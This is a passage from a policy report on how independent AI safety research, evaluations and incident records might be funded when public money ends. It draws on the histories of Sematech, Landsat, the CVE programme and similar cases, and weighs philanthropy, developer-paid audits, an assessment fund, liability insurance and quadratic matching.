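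Congress then provided $175 million for 2026, although the president's budget had requested nothing (NIST, *Budget Updates and Discussion*, 2026). The president's next budget again proposed eliminating the programme (IndustryWeek, 2026), but in July NIST (2026) invited applications to run 14 centres. Georgia's centre has since won $16.1 million over five years, which its host university must match, according to Georgia Tech's Enterprise Innovation Institute. After 38 years, the programme still relies on federal funding, which remains uncertain.

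### Replacing one federal budget with another

Manufacturing USA is a network of research institutes whose members include companies and universities. Each institute works on one kind of technology, such as 3-D printing. Planners expected an institute to support itself within five to seven years, according to *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

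In 2019 Congress allowed the Commerce and Energy departments to renew an institute's award after a review of its merits. It also dropped a requirement to consider whether a proposed institute could function without long-term federal money. By December 2024 the agencies had renewed their agreements with 12 of the 17 institutes. The Energy Department planned to stop funding one institute in 2026 because the department's priorities had changed, not because the institute could support itself.

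The agencies call an institute's core award baseline funding, and they judge its financial sustainability partly by how much of its money comes from other sources. By that measure, the nine institutes sponsored by the Defense Department did very well between 2019 and 2023. The table shows their income by source, using GAO's totals and percentages.

| Income of the Defense Department's institutes, in 2023 dollars | 2019 | 2023 |
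|---|---|---|
| Core award | $86 million | $93 million |
| Other federal money | About $85 million | About $605 million |
| Everything else | About $95 million | About $30 million |
| Total | $266 million | $729 million |

The share of funding from outside the core award rose from 68% to 87%, but the share from outside the federal government fell from about 35% to about 4%. One institute received over $350 million of the new federal money for a network of factories. Excluding that money, the non-federal share would still have been about 8%. The figures leave out donated equipment and services, which can be substantial. For example, one institute in the wider network received software licences worth $30.2 million.

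Anyone measuring private support for AI safety could make the same mistake. If an evaluator replaced a lost grant from a science agency with a contract from a defence ministry, its funding would look more diverse, but none of the new money would be private.

The Energy Department's delays in deciding on renewals became a rough, unplanned test of how institutes manage without new core funding. As a result of the delays, PowerAmerica, an institute for power electronics, ran out of core funding in April 2021 and received no more until late 2024. It shrank from 12 employees to four, and its spending on projects fell from $19 million in 2019 to under $4 million in 2023. It survived, partly on its reserves, so a reviewer who checked only for survival would have counted it as a success. Another institute, IACMI, had about $20 million left over from its first award and found other income, but it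 also cut back its projects.

GAO also interviewed 22 members of six institutes. A few said it would have been difficult or impossible to persuade their companies to pay the full cost of the research, or that their companies might not have shared the results. People who receive a subsidy have a reason to say this, and GAO warns that the sample isn't representative.

Politics may also have helped programmes win renewal. In 2023 the institutes' directors set up a non-profit to put their case to Congress. The MEP has a centre in every state, so senators have a local centre to defend. A renewal is therefore weak evidence that private money was unavailable. The people who depended on the programme may just have been better organised than the taxpayers who paid for it, as Stigler's account of regulation would predict.

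### Sematech's exit

In 1987, 14 leading American chipmakers formed Sematech, a research consortium, because they were losing market share. The federal government contributed $100 million a year, at first for five years. Although no law or condition required it, the consortium's board decided in 1994 to do without federal money after 1996, and the members carried on paying.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tests two explanations of what the Sematech consortium did for its members. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, chipmakers neglected research that their rivals could also use, and joining Sematech obliged them all to do more of it, which would justify a subsidy. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, the chipmakers had been doing much of the same research separately, and Sematech let them do it once, together.

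Suppose five companies each spend $10 million on the same tests, and a consortium could do them all for $15 million. Together the companies would save $35 million without anyone learning less, so they would have good reason to pay for the consortium themselves.

Irwin and Klenow compared the accounts of Sematech's members with those of other American semiconductor companies. They estimated that Sematech reduced its members' own research spending by about $300 million a year in total, which supports the sharing hypothesis. The fall was three times as large as the subsidy. It may mostly reflect research that members no longer had to duplicate, although a fall that large would look like extreme crowding out in a study of ordinary grants.

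The estimate isn't very secure. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a paper the National Academies published in 2003, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. Total spending also can't show which research the companies did. For example, they could have saved $400 million on duplicated tests and spent $100 million on shared projects that none would have funded alone. Total spending would then have fallen by $300 million even though the commitment hypothesis was partly right.

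GAO concluded in 1992 that Sematech had shown a consortium could improve an industry's technological position. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* describes how Irwin and Klenow disputed this. Even if a consortium helps its industry, it may not need a subsidy.

The members kept paying for Sematech after 1996, so it was worth its cost to them. That is probably better evidence than the estimate. Sematech closely resembles the $10 million study in the five-developer example, which the developers could afford to fund themselves if they could agree on who would pay. The early subsidy may have got the chipmakers to agree, though there is no way to know whether they would have agreed in 1987 without it.

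Sematech later took public money again. New York State spent hundreds of millions of dollars to bring the consortium's work to Albany. By about 2015 Intel and Samsung had left, and a state university institute absorbed what remained. A reviewer who found Sematech self-supporting in 1997 would have had to check again ten years later to see it turning to a different government for money.

### Selling pictures of the Earth

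Landsat satellites have photographed the world's land since 1972. NASA began the programme as research. The US government set out to turn it into a business under the *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984*, and a private company called EOSAT took over selling the images. The government hoped that sales would eventually pay for new satellites.

Too few customers bought Landsat images. According to a history by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the market was "still far from ripe", and the competing French SPOT satellites offered excellent pictures from 1986. Pentagon rules, which did not bind the French, kept Landsat's images too coarse to have military value. EOSAT charged as much as $4,400 for an image, which put many scientists off.

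In 1992 the U.S. Congress returned Landsat to the government. It found that full commercialisation could not happen "within the foreseeable future", though it kept this as a long-term goal, and that uncertainty about funding and management had put the programme's future in doubt. The next satellite, Landsat 6, failed at launch in 1993. The image record survived largely because Landsat 5, built to last three years, kept working for almost 29.

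The Congressional Research Service's *Landsat* explains that supporters value the programme for its long series of comparable images, which lets people document how land has changed. The images have been free since 2008, and use rose from about 50 images a day to several thousand after the government stopped charging. Another copy costs almost nothing to provide, so the price had been depriving people of images that could have been supplied to them at little cost.

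Private companies now make money by selling satellite images, often to governments. These are recent, detailed images of places that a particular customer cares about. Landsat provides a consistent record of the whole planet, which no single customer has enough reason to pay for. AI evaluation could divide in the same way. A hospital might buy a test of the chatbot it is about to install, but would have little reason to pay for a ten-year record of how every leading model performed on the same tests.

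### The National Guideline Clearinghouse

For 20 years the US government ran a free website that summarised guidelines for treating patients and compared those on similar topics. A federal health research agency created it with the American Medical Association and an association of health insurers. It closed in July 2018 because federal funding had run out, according to a notice from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, *AHRQ*, 2018). No one reviewed whether anyone else would provide the service.

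ECRI Institute, the non-profit that had built and maintained the National Guideline Clearinghouse site under contract, announced on the day the site went offline that it would continue the work (ECRI Institute, 2018). It first planned to let organisations that contributed guidelines use a new site free and to charge everyone else (MDedge, 2018). By the time the new site, the ECRI Guidelines Trust, opened in November 2018, ECRI had dropped the planned charge and offered free access to "the healthcare community" (ECRI Institute, 2018), although users had to register.

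The new site offered summaries of guidelines, with scorecards that rated them. Karen Schoelles, the director of the ECRI Guidelines Trust, told AAFP in *New Guidelines Trust Takes Place of AHRQ Clearinghouse* that the government's records became inaccessible when its website closed. ECRI had maintained the collection for 20 years, but according to Health Data Management's *ECRI practice guidelines to replace AHRQ clearinghouse*, it had to start from scratch.

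This is the most encouraging of the cases about open information, because a private body restored much of a free service within about four months. It was also unusually lucky that the contractor already employed people who knew how to do the work, had a charitable mission that covered the subject, and was willing to give the results away. The case does not show that users would have paid. It is also unclear how long a non-profit will keep providing a free service that earns it no income, and a promise to serve health professionals is narrower than a public website that any patient could read.

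### The CVE catalogue

The CVE programme assigns identification numbers to software flaws, and NIST's vulnerability database relies on these numbers. They let people be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the programme under contract to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The government has paid for the programme from the start.

MITRE's $57.8 million contract for the CVE programme was due to expire in April 2025. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported MITRE's statement that existing entries would stay online but that it would add no new ones. Hours before the expiry, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, to March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. The contract's expiry date was the only rule for ending the funding,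 and nobody had chosen it as a test of whether the programme still needed public money.

CISA still pays for the CVE programme. CVE board members had heard there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a January 2026 news article reposted on longform.social. A summary of the article, daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, adds that the programme has reportedly moved to a protected part of CISA's budget. But even board members can't see the contract, so outsiders can't check how much protection it gives or for how long.

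The scare prompted people to prepare alternatives. Some board members announced a new CVE Foundation, which Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) attributes to their worries about the existing structure. The European Union launched its own database, and some private firms reserved blocks of numbers.

Competition of this kind could make the service worse, because if two catalogues give the same flaw different numbers, security teams have to work out which entries match. A numbering system is most useful when everybody uses the same one. A private successor would therefore have to be close to a monopoly, and its users would want some control over its prices and rules.

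Several hundred organisations, including many software developers, already assign CVE numbers to flaws themselves. Public money pays for the central body that keeps their work consistent. An AI incident database might work the same way, with developers writing many of the entries and a public body setting the format and filling in what they leave out.

### Which functions can leave public funding

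| Programme | Main product | Exit rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | Sellable service: advice to small manufacturers | No federal money after a centre's sixth year | Congress removed the limit in 1998 |
| Manufacturing USA | Club research, shared among members | Self-support expected after five to seven years | Agencies had renewed 12 of 17 institutes by 2024 |
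| Sematech | Club research, shared among members | Temporary subsidy, whose end the members chose | Left federal funding after 1996 |
| Landsat | Images, first sold and now open | Transfer to a private seller under a 1984 law | Government took it back in 1992 |
| National Guideline Clearinghouse | Open information | None; the money ran out in 2018 | Closed; a non-profit built a free replacement |
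| CVE | Open information | Expiry of a contract | Last-minute extension; still federally funded |

The six cases only partly fit economic theory, which would predict that services and club research can leave public funding more easily than open information because their providers can exclude people who don't pay. Sematech left public funding but Manufacturing USA mostly hasn't, although both provide club research. The MEP could charge for its advice but still needed a subsidy.

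The difference between Sematech and Manufacturing USA may be due to their membership. Sematech's founders were 14 leading producers in a single industry, each large enough to gain a lot from better manufacturing methods. In 2024, according to GAO, large businesses made up only 14% of the members of the Manufacturing USA institutes it analysed, while small and medium-sized businesses made up 47% and academic institutions 23%. Seven institutes had reduced the cost of membership, which probably helped them attract members, but having more members doesn't necessarily increase an institute's income if each member pays less.

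The MEP's purpose made it hard for its centres to become self-supporting. Some could probably have survived as ordinary consultancies with richer clients, but they would then have stopped serving many of the small manufacturers for whom Congress had created them. An organisation can become self-supporting by giving up the work that justified its public money, and an AI evaluator would do this if it replaced its grants with confidential work for developers.

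Leading AI developers are more like Sematech's members than the MEP's clients, because they are few and rich and share some technical problems. Evaluations that a particular customer wants and shared research on problems that cost developers money are therefore good candidates for ending public funding. However, Sematech's research mainly helped the companies that paid for it, so its example is no reason to expect developers to take over research that mostly protects outsiders.

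Incident records and long-running public comparisons of models are the least likely to stop needing public funding. Landsat and CVE both had a great many users who depended on them, and neither could easily charge those users without making the product less useful. A donor may sometimes take over, as with the clearinghouse, but a public funder can't plan on it.

A programme can also become partly self-supporting. MEP clients pay some of the cost, and public funding keeps the price low enough for small firms to afford. Similar programmes abroad also combine fees with public funding. Germany's Fraunhofer Institutes, for example, charge clients for research but still received about €800 million from German governments in 2019. When Congress asked GAO in 2011 how to divide the MEP's costs, GAO found no basis for calculating the best share. It suggested only that the costs be assigned to those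 who benefit, which is sensible but requires measuring the benefits.

### Cases that point the other way

Six chosen cases can't establish how often programmes become self-supporting. People write more about programmes that end in a crisis or a long argument in Congress than about those that move quietly to private money. Even if these six had been a random sample, one clear success would be statistically compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to 64%.

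The main American internet backbone was another success. The National Science Foundation paid for it until 1995, when commercial networks took over the traffic. The new providers had plenty of customers and could disconnect anyone who didn't pay.

Internet domain name registration is a more surprising example, because it is a coordinating service much like CVE. The National Science Foundation paid for it until 1995, when the contractor began charging $50 a year for each name, and fees have supported the system ever since. But businesses want their domain names registered, whereas software companies would often prefer that nobody listed their flaws. Charging for each CVE number would discourage people from reporting problems, as would charging for each entry in an AI incident database.

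A scientific database can sometimes find paying users. In 2013, the National Science Foundation stopped funding the main database on *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that geneticists study. A new non-profit began charging universities and companies for subscriptions, and it releases the data to everyone after about a year. That delay is tolerable in plant genetics, but AI developers may have replaced a model by the time the public could read about its faults. The arrangement might suit research on general methods better than research on particular models.

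These examples weaken the claim that open information will always need public funding. They also suggest that a service could charge for a part that people want for themselves, such as a name on a register or early access to new data.

### Planning the exit

Several of the exits went badly for reasons that had little to do with whether private demand existed. The MEP's royalty plan, for example, relied on technology to fund the centres, but auditors had shown by 1991 that the centres' clients didn't want it. Congress could have reconsidered the six-year limit then, but it kept the limit for another seven years and granted extensions as centres reached it. An early check on whether anyone was buying would have been more useful than a deadline based on a forecast.

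A programme also needs an agreed measure of success. In 2019 GAO recommended that the agencies behind Manufacturing USA set performance goals with measurable targets. In 2025 they still hadn't fully done so, and expected to finish testing revised measures by 2027. By then the oldest institutes will have been open for about twice as long as they were originally expected to need federal money.

Delaying a funding decision can do as much damage as ending the funding. PowerAmerica lost two-thirds of its staff while the Energy Department was deciding whether to continue its funding, which was eventually restored. The department could have avoided much of this loss by deciding before the core funding ran out, or by paying for a skeleton staff in the meantime. An AI evaluator in the same position would lose people who could easily get much better-paid jobs at a developer, and they might not return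 once funding resumed.

The guideline clearinghouse needed a copy of its own records, which would have cost even less. A contract can require the operator to deposit the data, software and instructions with a library or another public archive, and to allow any successor to use them. This would cost very little compared with building the collection over 20 years. For an AI incident database, the archive would also have to hold confidential reports, and the people who submitted them would need to know from the start who might later take them over.

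## Private ways of paying for independent safety work

A good archive preserves a programme's records, but whoever takes them over also needs an income. A private source of money could replace a public one only if it is likely to last, pays for all four products (basic research, test methods, evaluations and incident records), leaves the results open, and doesn't let the developer under study control the research. Philanthropy comes closest to meeting these conditions today. Its main weakness is that a small number of people provide much of the money.

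### Philanthropy

Donors already support all four products, and most donors let researchers publish. METR, for example, is funded by donations and doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it relies on them for access to their models. But *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic support for outside assessors "unpredictable and insufficient".

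AI safety suddenly lost a large donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, stopped paying grants. The fund had become one of the field's largest supporters in less than a year. Its grant-holders had done nothing wrong, and they could not have foreseen the loss from any review of their work.

Much of the money that has arrived or been promised since depends on the value of AI companies. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's biggest donors, were early investors in Anthropic. The pledges by Anthropic's co-founders and the OpenAI Foundation depend largely on their shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If a foundation has $10 billion, including $8 billion in AI shares, and gives away 5% of its assets each year, a halving of the share price would cut its annual giving from $500 million to $300 million. Developers would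 probably cut their own safety teams in the same downturn, so a reviewer's finding during a boom that private money is plentiful could be badly wrong two years later.

This dependence has an advantage, because AI shares tend to rise when the technology is advancing and spreading quickly, which is also when people most need safety research. A donor could keep that advantage and reduce the danger by selling some shares in good years and putting the proceeds into an endowment.

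Share ownership also gives a donor a reason to dislike certain findings. A study that led a government to restrict Anthropic's models would cost Anthropic's shareholders money, including any who had funded the study. Many of these donors care more about safety than about their returns, and they are shareholders rather than the developer itself. Still, a researcher who wants to investigate a company would be wise to find a donor who doesn't own part of it.

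A few donors can also narrow the field without meaning to. If two foundations provide most of the money and neither thinks a topic is promising, hardly anyone will study it, however good the case for it.

### Contracts between developers and assessors

Developers can pay outside firms to test their models. This funding could last as long as developers want good test results to show customers, but it mainly pays for evaluations of particular models, and the developer usually decides whether anyone else may read them.

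Having AI companies pay their assessors also creates a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many assessors are small and may depend on regular contracts from one AI company. Some of their staff may have come from AI companies and still hold shares that they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a developer later. As a warning, Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. The study of pollution auditors in Gujarat is better evidence because it directly compared auditors who were chosen and paid by factories with auditors who weren't, and found that the first group reported far fewer violations.

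An accountancy firm can have hundreds of clients, so losing one hardly matters. An AI assessor can't protect itself this way, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. If it earns $10 million a year and $4 million comes from one developer, a harsh report could lead that developer to leave and force the assessor to lay off two-fifths of its staff.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that assessors who work with a single AI company should rotate after a set period, as the auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must. Assessors would then have less to gain from keeping any one client. But if three assessment firms rotate among five developers, a firm that is hard on one developer still has to worry that the other four won't hire it. Rotation would work better if someone other than the developer chose the next assessor.

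### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is for AI companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement might also reduce the antitrust problems that arise when competitors pool their money. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first contributions by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.

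The fund would set minimum standards for assessors, including good security of their own and experience in trying to make models misbehave. It would approve a range of test methods and update them as the technology changed. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or 50 cents for every $1,000. When they wrote in 2025, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million a year. They compare this with what large American companies pay to have their accounts audited.

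The same rate would now raise much more. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned capital spending was 77% above the previous year's $410 billion.

| | Capital spending | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest company in Koivula and Tlaie's range | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Four companies together, 2025 | $410 billion | $205 million |
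| Four companies together, 2026 plans | $725 billion | About $363 million |

The last figure is more than 20 times CAISI's current annual funding. It is probably too high, because the companies' capital spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. If two-thirds of that spending counted, the fund would receive about $242 million. Even that might be more than the few competent assessors could spend well, so the fund would have reason to pay for training and better test methods too.

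Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the contribution. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and the cost of a rented data centre appears in its owner's capital spending. The formula would therefore charge Amazon for servers it rents to hospitals, while collecting too little from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose models most need testing. A charge on all the computing power a developer uses for its models, whether rented or owned, would be fairer, though harder to calculate.

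Under the proposal, the developer under study would play no part in choosing the assessor, which is an improvement on direct contracts. But Koivula and Tlaie don't say who would have the right to publish an assessment.

#### Whether companies would pay

Koivula and Tlaie open with an encouraging example of safety work funded without taxes. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the safety organisation TÜV.

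However, a boiler explosion usually destroys the owner's property, so boiler owners would have wanted inspections even if they cared nothing for their neighbours. Many AI tests, by contrast, mainly protect strangers.

A voluntary fund also encourages free riding. Suppose five companies would each owe about $73 million. If one refuses to pay, it saves $73 million while the other four still provide $290 million. It also benefits from any public trust in the industry that the assessments create. The fund could respond by refusing to assess the models of companies that don't pay, and some customers might then avoid those models. That threat would be strongest for assessments that customers care about. The developers' record so far is not very promising. Their AI Safety Fund began with a little over $10 million in total, about 3% of what the formula would raise in one year.

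A legislature could make the contribution compulsory, but the levy would then be much like a tax. The state would set the rate, decide which spending counts and punish companies that didn't pay. Like the dues that paid for English lighthouses, the levy would spare general taxpayers the cost, but the fund would still depend on a government that could lower the rate or redirect the money. Someone who supports a sunset because public budgets are tight might accept this as private provision, but not someone who wants the government to leave the field altogether.

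### Audits that the law requires

A law can also create demand by requiring developers to hire assessors. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A registry of auditors, such as California's, makes assessors easier to find but doesn't by itself require anyone to hire one.

The most detailed federal plan is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, each company would have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI's director.

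The organisation would check whether the developer was following its own safety framework and whether that framework dealt adequately with catastrophic risks. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. This is much better access than most outside researchers get now.

The draft includes some safeguards against lenient assessors. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their sources of funding. The director could order another audit to reproduce an earlier finding, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The director would also have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the developer would still choose its assessor, and the draft would protect assessors from almost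 all lawsuits over catastrophes, so a lenient assessor could lose its licence but would rarely have to pay damages.

The public would learn little from the audits, because they would go to CAISI and the draft exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Developers would have to publish their own risk assessments, but could remove trade secrets and security details.

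The market for these audits might also be short-lived. The requirement would start within a year of the law's passage and lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it, which leaves time for at most five rounds. If six developers qualified, there would be at most 30 audits in total. That isn't much work to support a new profession, although assessors might invest anyway if they expected a renewal.

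#### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills. They put the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the bill's introduction in July. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists ongoing assessments of "very large frontier developers" among the bill's requirements.

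The non-profit Fathom supports the bill partly because it licenses competing verification organisations, which could improve their methods over time. But if developers choose their assessors, an assessor can win customers by charging less or being more lenient, and developers may notice both more easily than they notice better methods.

As first introduced, the bill would have prevented states from imposing new audit requirements, which could have stopped Illinois's audits before they began. In November Trahan outlined a version that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human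 involvement. By 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which may make the demand for audits more durable, since the largest customers for audits aren't fighting the act. OpenAI may also support it because audit requirements would burden smaller competitors more. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warning that such requirements can become "regulatory moats" that protect established companies. A $5 million audit is a trivial cost for OpenAI but a serious one for a small competitor, though the revenue threshold in the original draft would exempt the smallest.

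A voluntary agreement is weaker. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company could drop its auditor in a bad year without breaking the law.

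#### What audit money would leave out

Laws that require audits could fund many evaluations but little basic research. If six developers each bought two audits a year at $5 million per audit, the assessors would earn $60 million, and nearly all of it would pay the people who do the audits. A 10% profit would leave $6 million a year for anything else, and the assessors' owners would want some of that.

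Assessors have reasons to develop test methods. The Great American AI Act draft would require applicants to explain how their methods would keep pace with new models, and better tests could let an assessor work faster. But an assessor would have no reason to share those tests with competitors or to study how future AI systems might work. Audit reports could improve incident records if CAISI published the information in them, but the draft leaves most of it confidential.

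Private assessors also can't do every kind of evaluation. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Representative Josh Gottheimer's view that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is promoting his own bill, which would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. But his point about clearances is strong for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since the people who design those tests may need to know weapons secrets. A government might have to keep paying for these tests even if private audits flourished.

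### Insurers as funders of research

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argued in December 2025 that a well-designed insurance requirement could pay for some of the shared research that audits leave out. An insurer pays when its customers cause harm, so it gains from research that makes harm less likely.

Suppose five developers each have $2 billion of cover, and a research project would reduce each one's chance of making a full claim by half a percentage point a year. Expected claims would fall by $10 million for each developer, or $50 million in total. An insurer that covered all five would pay $30 million for the project. If five insurers covered one developer each, none of them would, because each would save only $10 million. The argument therefore depends on having a single insurer.

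The study expects the ordinary insurance market to produce something quite different, and sets demanding conditions:

- Only the few developers at the frontier would have to buy the insurance, and it would cover only named catastrophic risks. A broader requirement would attract many insurers, who would mostly wait to see what claims came in.
- Each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more, and insurers could not exclude harms such as biological attacks or the failure of power grids. Insurers normally exclude these.
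- Developers could not use "captives", which are insurance companies that they own themselves. Google or Microsoft would otherwise insure itself, and no money would be pooled for research.
- The insurer would need a strong financial rating, so that it couldn't charge too little and then fail to pay.

Few insurers would offer such policies willingly. Conversations with insurers suggested that some might provide a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. According to the study, the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which they would own together, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't form one.

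If courts ask only whether a developer followed normal industry practice, a single insurer has a reason to keep that practice undemanding, because research that raised the standard would expose its customers to more claims. The study therefore favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

American Nuclear Insurers is one precedent for an insurer that takes safety seriously. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts its premiums according to the findings. Cristian Trout, the study's author, has some interest in its conclusion because he works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

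#### Limits of the insurance argument

An insurer would still value research much less than society does. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, cutting its probability by half a percentage point is worth $5 billion to society, but only $10 million to an insurer with a $2 billion policy limit. The study argues that a high limit reduces this problem because, beyond some level of damages, developers and insurers probably wouldn't take much more care anyway. That may be true of a developer's routine precautions, but it seems less likely for research, where there is usually another useful project to fund.

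The study also accepts that insurers wouldn't pay for speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on their customers' existing products. It expects more support for controlling untrustworthy AI agents, testing for dangerous capabilities and possibly understanding how models work inside. The requirement would therefore lead insurers to fund some basic research, but probably not the kind that takes 20 years to become useful.

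Independence is a bigger difficulty. The study predicts that a mutual would invest the most in safety, because its owners would share the savings, and it suggests that developers could lend the mutual their engineers. But developers would then jointly own the body that funds research on them, so that research wouldn't count as independent. A body run by insurance companies would be more independent, but the study predicts that it would charge more and invest less in reducing losses.

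A mutual might also protect its members from bad publicity. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging facts about both companies began to emerge. The two settled under pressure from other nuclear companies. The American nuclear industry later became unusually good at regulating itself, so a group of companies can improve safety while hiding embarrassing information. A mutual that hid such information would be a poor substitute for a programme of public information. A government could reduce the problem by making publication a condition of the mutual's licence.

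### Quadratic matching

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) earlier proposed a different insurance scheme for disasters too large for any private insurer. The government would provide the cover and charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. It would use the fees to top up developers' contributions to safety research, following a formula devised by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl.

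Under their formula, called quadratic funding, a project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the amounts that each of *n* contributors gives. The government pays the difference between this total and what the contributors gave. The table shows four ways of giving a project the same $5 million.

| Contributions | Project receives | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $5 million | $5 million | Nothing |
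| One gives $3 million and two give $1 million each | $13.9 million | $8.9 million |
| Five developers give $1 million each | $25 million | $20 million |
| One developer poses as 100 donors who give $50,000 each | $500 million | $495 million |

The government adds nothing in the first row because a developer that pays alone presumably expects to keep most of the benefit. Support from five developers suggests that the project helps all of them.

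The formula is designed to solve the free-rider problem exactly. When five developers give equal amounts, an extra dollar from one of them brings the project about $5. Each will therefore keep giving as long as another $5 of research is worth at least $1 to it, or 20 cents per dollar of research. At that threshold, another dollar of research is worth $1 to the five together, which satisfies Samuelson's rule for how much of a public good to produce.

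However, the rule counts only the benefits to people who contribute. Matching among the five developers in the earlier example would not fund the $30 million study, because the developers would ignore the $40 million it was worth to outsiders. Trout responds that the risk-based fee makes developers pay for the danger they create, so research that protects outsiders also lowers their fees. This works only if the experts' estimates are good and change when the research succeeds.

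#### Collusion and fraud

In the last row of the table, the developer gives the same $5 million as in the first row, but the government pays $495 million because it believes that 100 separate donors support the project. Checking donors' identities would stop the crudest version of this, but a developer could still pass money through universities, suppliers or friendly foundations.

Real donors can also collude. Suppose each of five developers has a $5 million project that helps nobody else. If each pays for its own, the government adds nothing. If they each agree to give $1 million to each of the five projects, every developer still spends $5 million, but each project receives $25 million and the government pays $100 million in total. Trout proposes "basic defenses" against collusion and fraud, which seem too modest for sums like these. A handful of developers could easily reach such an agreement,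 although a regulator would also have few companies to watch.

A fixed budget would limit the damage. If the government had only $40 million for those five projects, it could cut every match to two-fifths of the full amount. But then an extra dollar would no longer attract the full match, so contributors would give less than Samuelson's rule requires.

Quadratic matching also isn't really a private source of money, since the state provides most of the budget in the successful cases. It lets developers choose the research questions, too. Contributions from foundations and universities would help, but the method is better suited to research that developers want and won't pay for individually than to research about the developers themselves.

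### A research resource that runs on donations

Some independent researchers need computing power more than cash. Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation has piloted a National AI Research Resource that gives researchers computing time, data and software. A bill that Obernolte and the Democrat Don Beyer reintroduced in March 2025 would make the resource permanent. According to MeriTalk (2025), under this version of the bill the resource would run on donations from federal agencies and industry, with no new federal funding.

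It would be wrong to call this private support if most of the donations came from government agencies. Computing time from the Energy Department is public money, even if it appears in a different budget. The Defense Department's manufacturing institutes had the same problem.

Companies' donations of computing time would be hardest to get when computing power was scarce, because a company that can sell every hour gives up revenue by donating any. Researchers could therefore lose access during booms, when there would be the most new models to study. A three-year commitment from each donor would reduce this risk.

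The arrangement has an advantage over direct gifts from developers. A committee under the White House science office would oversee the resource and an office in the National Science Foundation would manage it, so the company that donated the computers wouldn't have to choose the projects. But the company would still keep some of the control that the committee was meant to remove if it gave credits that worked only with its own models, or forbade researchers to publish tests of them.

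Even generous donations would not cover other costs. A university team that receives $1 million of free computing time still needs money to pay its researchers.

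## Writing a sunset condition

No private source yet pays reliably for all the work that governments now support, so a law that ends public funding needs a way to determine when one does. A bill to give CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, a basis in law already has a sunset clause. The clause lacks almost everything the proposal would require, which makes it a useful example.

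### The sunset in H.R. 9363

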